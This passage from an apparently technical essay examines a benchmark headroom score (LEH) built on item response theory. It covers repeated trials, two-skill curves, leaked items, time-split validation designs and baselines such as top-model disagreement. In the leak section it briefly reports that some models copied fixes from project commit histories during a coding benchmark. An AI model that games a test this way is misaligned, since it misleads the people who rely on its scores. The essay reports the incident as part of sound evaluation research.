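Asking an easy item repeatedly is another way to get more information from it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row, the average for those five fell to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the single-try score and by 29.4 points on the stricter one.

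Much of that widening is arithmetic. A model of ability 2 solves item A from the earlier example 98.9% of the time, and the item has an LEH of 0.016. If the model must solve it 16 times in a row, its chance of success falls to 0.989¹⁶, or 84%, and the slope at θ* = 2 rises to 0.22. But the stricter score requires 16 answers, and if the tries are independent given ability, it carries a Fisher information of 0.36, slightly less than the 0.39 from counting how many of the 16 are correct.

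Real tries are not independent in this way, because models fail some questions every time and others only occasionally. In the published results, the stricter score seems to separate models better. If the margins of error for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are treated as independent, the gap between the two models is about 4.3 standard errors on a single try and 6.6 on the stricter score. This is probably because the stricter score gives more weight to occasional failures, where the models differ more consistently. Repeated trials are therefore a practical way to recover headroom from items with a success rate near 100%, though they require many more runs.

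### Two skills on one ability scale

The same benchmark shows how uneven top models are. In mathematics and following procedures, Gemini 4 Carbon met the strict standard on 97.5% of the groups and GPT-6.2 Astra on 98.3%. On questions about images, the figures were 69.9% and 90.2%, so no single ability value can describe both results.

A two-skill curve shows what this does to LEH. Let θ₁ be skill with text, θ₂ skill with images, and

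P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k)))

where k sets the difficulty. Suppose that the two skills were equal in every calibration model, and that the best model has both at 2. The three items below all have k = 3. On a single scale, they have the same curve as item C, with a = 1.5, b = 2 and an LEH of 0.375.

| Item | a₁ | a₂ | Success now | Success if only text skill rises to 3 | Success if only image skill rises to 3 |
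|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Image | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Mixed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% | 68% | 68% |

If the next model improves only on text and the benchmark has equal numbers of text, image and mixed items, a one-scale fit would put the model's ability at 2.46 and its chance of success at 67% on every item. That 67% would be about right for the mixed items, 15 percentage points too low for the text items and 17 too high for the image items.

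If the skills rise by u₁ and u₂ per step, the slope is (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂) × P(1 − P). Ordinary LEH sets both u₁ and u₂ to 1, matching how the skills rose together among the calibration models. It forecasts well only if the next model improves in the same proportions. The calibration data can't be used to predict a departure from those proportions, because the three items look identical until a model with uneven skills appears.

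If the calibration models already differ in their mix of skills, a fit can recover more than one scale. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, fitted such curves to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark was for, it found two main abilities, which matched general reasoning and safety.

Some benchmarks depend on a different ability from the one they were meant to test. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A high LEH on a BBQ item would therefore mostly reflect room for improvement in reasoning. Scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, mostly tracked safety, but scores on its questions about copyrighted text tracked it much less.

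BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used each model's average score on the benchmark. This comparison doesn't show that two scales are better than one, because a single-scale fit would also account for how hard each question is. The plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their predicted scores on randomly held-out questions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. Separating safety from reasoning doesn't help with a benchmark that mixes, say, mathematics and coding.

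Models can differ on individual items even when their estimated ability on a benchmark is the same. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared such models from OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench. Their chances of success differed on 13 of almost 300 items by one test and on 17 by another, though the number depends on which ability estimate is used. On items like these, the next top model's gain may depend on which company builds it.

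With two skill scales, each item needs at least one more parameter, which must be estimated from the few models near the top. Calculating headroom also requires a forecast of which skill will improve. A modest first step is to calculate LEH separately for groups of items that plainly need different skills, using the best model on each group.

### Leaked items

If an item's answer leaks into training data, the item becomes easier for models trained afterwards, and its curve shifts left for them. Suppose item C has b = 2 for older models but b = −1 for newer ones that have seen the answer. A newer model of ability 2 then has a 98.9% chance of success instead of 50%, and LEH is 0.016 instead of 0.375. An analyst using the old curve would overestimate the item's headroom for newer models.

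Fitting both generations of models together can make an item appear to have headroom it lacks. Newer models also tend to be more able, so models below some ability fail a leaked item and models above it pass, just as they would on an item with high discrimination. Suppose every model above ability 1.5 has seen the answer to a very hard item. A fit might give a = 3 and b = 1.5, which makes the LEH 0.45 at θ* = 2. The true slope there is close to zero, because the newest models all answer correctly.

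Zhou and colleagues suspected that items with an unusually high guessing floor had leaked. The floor reveals a leak only if weak models have also seen the answer. If only recent, strong models have seen it, the leak affects the item's difficulty or discrimination instead.

Wrong answer keys offer a more direct test of whether a model has seen a benchmark's labels, since a capable model otherwise has little reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Skywork's developers may have trained it on the benchmark's labels or tuned it too closely to that kind of test, but the answers alone can't show which.

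A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. In that case the remedy is to remove the histories and rerun the models.

If an item has leaked into training data, an analyst can give it one difficulty for models trained before the leak and another for models trained after it. The analyst then needs items that haven't leaked to place both groups of models on the same ability scale. This works only if the analyst knows roughly when the leak happened and has enough models from before and after it.

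## How a headroom measure should be validated

People can make three different claims for a headroom score like LEH, and each needs its own evidence:

- The score is stable: it comes out about the same if someone fits the curves to a somewhat different set of models. Refitting is enough to test this.
- The score predicts which items will separate later models. Testing this takes answers from models that played no part in the fit.
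- The score improves decisions about which items to keep. The test here is whether a benchmark shortened with LEH works better than one shortened by a simpler rule.

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. The number of letters in an item is perfectly stable, because it doesn't depend on any model's answers, but it probably predicts very little. A score could also predict well but not improve any decision if counting the top models' failures predicted just as well.

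Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes concurrent validity, agreement with a standard available today, from predictive validity, agreement with a later outcome. Headroom is how well an item can still separate future top models, so a headroom score needs predictive validity.

### The 2021 stability check

Vania and colleagues describe one check as validating LEH's ability to detect near-future improvements. They fitted the curves to all 18 models, and again without RoBERTa-Large, RoBERTa-Base, XLM-R and ALBERT-XXL-v2, which presumably left BERT-Large as the strongest model. They then compared the 75th-percentile LEH of each of the 29 test sets in the two fits.

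The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.955 and a median absolute difference of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The five test sets that moved by more than 0.02 were SQuAD2.0, CommonsenseQA, MuTual, Quoref and HellaSwag.

They conclude only that the fitted curves are not overly sensitive to the exact characteristics of the current best models. The check supports this for most test sets, but less strongly for the top of the ranking, since Quoref and HellaSwag were two of the three leaders. If the scores had the same average and spread in both fits, the published figures would imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 across the test sets. A shift of 0.02 would then be nearly half a standard deviation, which could easily change the order of neighbouring test sets.

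This check was not a forecast test. The two fits share 70 of the 90 respondents, the same items and presumably the same priors. If the priors or the answer formats determined most of the scores, the two fits would agree closely even if LEH predicted nothing. The check also compares only slopes with slopes, and doesn't test the second fit's predictions against the answers of the four strongest models.

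It isn't clear at which ability the second fit measured the slopes. Vania and colleagues don't state it, and the README of their released code, nyu-mll's *Comparing Test Sets with IRT*, doesn't either. There are two natural choices:

- They may have used the best remaining model, as the definition of LEH suggests. In that case they compared slopes at two different abilities, and the high correlation would mean that the ranking of test sets barely depends on θ*. This would be surprising for a score that is supposed to be local.
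- They may have kept ALBERT-XXL-v2's ability from the first fit. The second fit would then have had no models near that ability, so the check would test how well the curves extrapolate. But they would have had to convert the ability to the second fit's scale first.

The same data could support a small test of whether headroom forecasts which items will separate stronger models. Someone could take the fit without the four strongest models, calculate each item's slope at BERT-Large's ability, and check whether the stronger models beat BERT-Large mainly on items with a high slope. The team released all the models' answers, so this wouldn't require running any models. It would be a weak test, because only four models are held out and the 12 MiniBERTas in the fit are small versions of RoBERTa.

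### Looking back at the 2021 forecasts

Vania and colleagues expected further progress on Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO, but thought future models were unlikely to improve on apparently solved test sets such as SNLI and MNLI.

HellaSwag is the only one of these five in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where it came eighth of 11 on LEH. They describe it as comparatively easy, with many items that strong models readily solve. This might look like a failed forecast. However, a steep item should have a high LEH at first and then saturate quickly. Here are two invented benchmarks whose items all have b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1:

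| Ability of the best model | Accuracy on steep items (a = 3) | Accuracy on shallow items (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 3.5 | 99% | 68% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 73% |

At ability 2, LEH is higher for the steep items. This correctly predicts where the next model improves more: it gains 32 percentage points on the steep items and 6 on the shallow ones. Between abilities 3.5 and 4, the gain is less than 1 point on the steep items and 5 on the shallow ones. Someone who checked the forecast only against this last range would conclude that LEH had been higher for the wrong benchmark.

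Saturation alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecast of headroom was right. That depends on how the scores rose. HellaSwag was always going to saturate fairly soon, because RoBERTa-Large already scored 84.1%, which left later models at most 15.9 points to gain. If a series of models gained those points one after another, the forecast was right. If one generation of models reached the ceiling together, HellaSwag separated old models from new ones but not the new ones from each other. If the scores rose because answers had leaked, the rise didn't reflect ability. A low LEH in 2025 is compatible with all three cases.

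Even a full record of scores for these five test sets would be poor evidence that LEH adds anything to a model's failure rate. RoBERTa-Large failed at least 15.9% of the items in each of the three test sets that led the forecast, and at most 10.3% of those in SNLI and MNLI, so its failure rate separates the two groups just as LEH does.

Test sets on which the two measures disagree, such as ARC-Challenge, are more informative. RoBERTa-Large failed 62.5% of ARC-Challenge, the highest share of any of the 29 test sets, yet it was not in the top three on LEH. By 2025 ARC-Challenge had the easiest items of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues studied, so models had almost certainly gained far more on it than the 15.9 points that HellaSwag had left to gain. Over those years, the failure rate would have been a better guide than LEH to which of the two benchmarks had more room for improvement.

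This is only one comparison, and it is rough because the two studies differ in training and item selection. Four years is also much longer than the near future LEH was meant for.

### Item selection and human preference

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a smaller set of well-chosen items ranks models better. They selected 400 or 1,000 items by several rules and compared the resulting rankings with a reference ranking. The reference combined Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, two leaderboards based on people's judgements of models' answers.

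Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without the weak models, the results were:

| Items used | τ | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.238 | 13 of 21 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.238 | 13 of 21 |
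| 400 with the highest Fisher information | 0.714 | 18 of 21 |
| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.905 | 20 of 21 |

Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of pairs. The values of τ fit the 21 pairs that seven models form, but not the 28 that all eight strong models would form, so one model was probably missing from the reference ranking.

Two unrelated rankings of seven models would agree on at least 20 of 21 pairs only about once in 720 tries. They would agree on at least 13 pairs 28% of the time, so the full set of items could easily have reached 13 by chance. The improvement from 13 to 20 pairs may still come from very few models, since moving one model from last place to first changes the order of six pairs.

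Selecting the most discriminating items did much less to separate the strong models. They scored almost identically on the 400 steepest items, as we would expect if those items' curves are steep at abilities far below θ*.

The results are less encouraging when the weak models are included. The full set had a τ of 0.644, and the 1,000 items with the highest information had 0.689. These values fit ten models, which form 45 pairs, with 8 pairs in the wrong order for the full set and 7 for the selected items. All 8 of the full set's errors were between strong models, but only 1 of the selected items' errors was. The other 6 must have involved at least one weak model. The three weak models form only 3 pairs among themselves, so at least 3 of those 6 errors were between a weak model and a strong one.

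The spread of the scores is also odd. The ten models' scores had a variance of 0.0434 on all items and 0.0039 on the selected ones (standard deviations of about 21 and 6 percentage points), so the weak models scored nearly as well as the strong ones on the selected items. If Zhou and colleagues used the same 1,000 items in both comparisons, the selection may have found items on which these particular strong models happen to differ, rather than items that need more ability.

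The curves came from the answers of the same models that the selected items were then used to rank, so the experiment can't show whether the items would rank other models equally well. Testing the items on new models would show this. Agreement with the arenas is evidence of what Stanford AIMS Lab calls concurrent validity, but the arenas rely on people's preferences, which may not be a good standard for a model's quality.

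Zhou and colleagues also didn't test LEH as a selection rule. Across their 11 benchmarks, the rank correlation between mean LEH and mean Fisher information is 0.88, so selecting by either measure might well produce similar sets of items. But selection depends on the few highest-scoring items, where differences in discrimination can change the order.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Mandujano Reyes couldn't repeat the comparison with human preference because the public arenas had retired several of the older models. The reanalysis instead used an internal standard, the ranking of the 12 models by their estimated ability on the full set of items. It used two versions of Fisher information to choose subsets of 50 to 1,000 items, and compared each subset with the average of 20 random subsets.

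Neither way of selecting items by Fisher information reliably beat random selection. With 1,000 items and plain accuracy as the score, random subsets reached a τ of about 0.89, compared with 0.69 for items chosen by ordinary Fisher information and 0.87 for items chosen by information averaged over uncertain difficulty. Across all subset sizes and both scoring methods, the selected items beat random subsets in one of 20 comparisons, by 0.001.

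Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the internal ranking, which is easy to recover from any reasonable subset because it comes from the same fitted curves. This explains why random subsets did well, but not why selected items often did much worse. A likely reason is that a random subset has about the same mix of items as the full set, while any selection changes the mix. Items that suit the strongest models may also rank the weak ones badly, as they seem to have done in the 2025 results.

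The two studies are compatible. The strong models' ranking on all items had little in common with human preference, so a subset's ranking can move closer to one while moving away from the other. The internal ranking is also a poor target because the order of most of its models is uncertain.

### Why the held-out models should be stronger

Research on a related problem suggests that checking LEH on randomly held-out models, though easier, would make the score look better than it is.

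Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and tested them on the rest. In the other, they fitted them to the weakest half and tested them on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods:

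| Method | Random split | Stronger models held out |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the best of many random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| P-IRT (based on item curves) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GP-IRT (item curves plus a weighted average) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method with the lowest error on the random split had nearly three times the error of a plain average once the test models were stronger. The two methods that use item curves held up much better, but they also lost their advantage over the plain average. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW predicts the missing answers from other models' results and uses the 50 observed answers to correct its errors. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same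 pattern in a similar test, with AIPW doing best, followed by random sampling.

These studies estimated overall accuracy, not how well each item separates models, and they split the models by accuracy instead of release date. Still, LEH depends on the same kind of extrapolation from weaker models to stronger ones.

Other researchers have split models by date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best benchmark score that models reach with a given amount of training compute. The researchers fitted curves to one period's models and tested them on the next period's, repeating this three times. The average calibration error on the later models was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. The curves were stable on four of six benchmarks, but later models beat the predictions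 on hard competition mathematics. The test covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had also used, whereas a test of LEH must extrapolate because headroom is about abilities above θ*.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* is closer to what LEH needs, because it works with single items and uses the models of one half-year as references for those of the next. However, it includes the later models when fitting its item curves, so the curves are not forecasts.

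### A time-split test, step by step

A direct test of LEH could combine the useful parts of these studies:

1. Fix a cut-off date. Before looking at any later results, write down which items, outcomes and baselines the test will use.
2. Fit the curves only to models released before the cut-off. Calculate every item's LEH, then freeze the scores and the curves. The makers of *GIM* already freeze their item parameters so that they can score future models without refitting.
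3. Run later models on every item, including those with an LEH near zero. Use the same test setup as before, and several tries per item if the budget allows.
4. Estimate each later model's ability from other items.
5. Measure how well each item separates the later models.
6. Check whether items with a higher LEH separated them better, and whether LEH did this better than simple baselines.
7. Repeat the test with models released within three, six and twelve months of the cut-off, and with several cut-off dates.

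Step 4 prevents a circular result. If a model's total score includes the item under test, even an item answered at random will correlate with the total. With n independent, equally noisy items, the correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 items and 0.10 for 100. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which describes a benchmark of questions about collections of documents, avoids this by correlating each item with the total on the other items. For LEH, one could randomly split the items in half, estimate ability on one half, test the scores on the other, and then swap the halves. The items used to estimate ability must separate the later models, or errors in the ability estimates will hide real differences between items.

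Two outcomes are sensible for step 5. The gain in success from the best calibration model to the later models shows whether an item registered progress. The difference in success between stronger and weaker later models shows whether the item helps to rank them. An item that every later model solves can show a large gain but little difference between those models. A validation should also report results for models above θ* separately, because many new releases are small, cheap models that are weaker than the best calibration model.

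The outcome for a single item is very noisy. Suppose we compare the four strongest of eight later models with the four weakest, and each model answers the item once. If the models solve the item about half the time, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 35 percentage points. If the two sets of models are 0.3 units of ability apart, the expected difference on an item like C (a = 1.5, b = 2) is only 11 points. Averaging over 1,000 such items would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points if the items were independent. It therefore makes sense to sort the items into perhaps ten groups by LEH and compare the group averages.

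The frozen curves also predict how much each group will gain. The group with the highest LEH will probably gain less than predicted, because the highest estimates tend to be overestimates. If the groups' actual gains still follow the predicted order, LEH is useful for ranking items but not for forecasting the size of the gain.

Validation requires several horizons because the right order of items changes over time, as the steep and shallow benchmarks above show. We expect LEH to do best over a short horizon and items above θ* to catch up later. Validation also requires several cut-off dates because a method that worked before can fail when a new kind of model appears, as happened with the first reasoning models in the transcript study.

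Leaked items can also distort the result. *GIM* offers a partial check by estimating each model's ability separately on its 615 public and 205 private items. It plans to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. A test of LEH could be rerun without such models to see whether the result changes.

### Baselines that LEH has to beat

Disagreement among the top models is the most demanding simple baseline. Take three models with the same ability and let P be their chance of success on an item. If they answer independently, the chance that they don't all get the same result is

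1 − P³ − (1 − P)³ = 3P(1 − P)

With c = 0 and d = 1, LEH is aP(1 − P), so the chance of disagreement is 3 × LEH / a. Items with the same discrimination therefore rank in the same order by chance of disagreement as by LEH. For the five example items, the chance is 75% for C, 45% for B and D, and 3% for A and E.

LEH can predict later separation better than disagreement does only when items differ in discrimination. Suppose items X and Y both have b = θ*, but a = 1.5 for X and a = 0.1 for Y. Three models at θ* will disagree 75% of the time on each item. X has an LEH of 0.375 and Y has an LEH of only 0.025, because the probability of success on Y is close to 50% at any ability. If the fit estimates this difference in discrimination correctly, LEH will be the better predictor. If the estimated discriminations are mostly noise, as they may be with a dozen models, LEH may do worse than disagreement.

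LEH also has the practical advantage of giving every item its own score. Three answers can only show whether the models disagreed, so many items tie, whereas LEH's fitted curve also uses the weaker models' answers.

The failure rate of the top models estimates how much scores on an item can still rise. It should work well over long horizons and badly on items with wrong answer keys. Existing studies use cruder versions of it. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* sets aside items that at most 10% of its 16 models solve, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* treats an item as saturated if the top three reference models all solve it.

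A random baseline is also worth including, but it is easy to beat, because almost any score that gives low values to items every model solves would predict separation better than random choice.

### Treating model families as clusters

Related models may share training data and methods, so twenty later models from four developers don't count as 20 independent tests. As with the fit itself, resampling whole families gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty more accurately than resampling single models.

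*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) leaves out one model family at a time, so that no relative of the test model contributes to the fit. A time-split test could also leave out families, or it could report separate results for later models with and without relatives among the calibration models. Models without relatives are the harder test. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that most methods had larger errors for models whose answers were less similar to those of earlier models.

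With few families, the conclusion will be tentative however many items there are. If neither measure were better, LEH would still beat disagreement in all five independent families with probability 1 in 32, or about 3%, and in four of the five fairly often. Additional cut-off dates help less than they seem to, because the same families and many of the same items appear each time.

### Testing the decision to keep or drop items

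A successful forecast would not show whether people should use LEH to shorten benchmarks. To test this, one could take a large benchmark at the cut-off date and make short versions of 500 items each, chosen by LEH, by disagreement, by failure rate and at random. One would then run later models on every version and count how many pairs of models each version ranks correctly.

The correct ranking of the models has to come from outside the benchmark, for example from human preference or a set of new tasks. If it came from the full benchmark, random selection would have the same advantage as in the 2026 reanalysis. All the short versions of the benchmark also need the same scoring method, because IRT and plain accuracy weight the items differently.

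Adding a version with 1,000 random items would be useful. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt held out the stronger models, a plain average over 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any other method had with 50 items. If 1,000 random items also rank later models better than 500 items chosen by LEH, running more items may be simpler than fitting curves, at least where each run takes little compute.

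Finally, someone should keep running the discarded items on new models. LEH would discard unreached items like E early, and only these runs can show when those items would have become useful.
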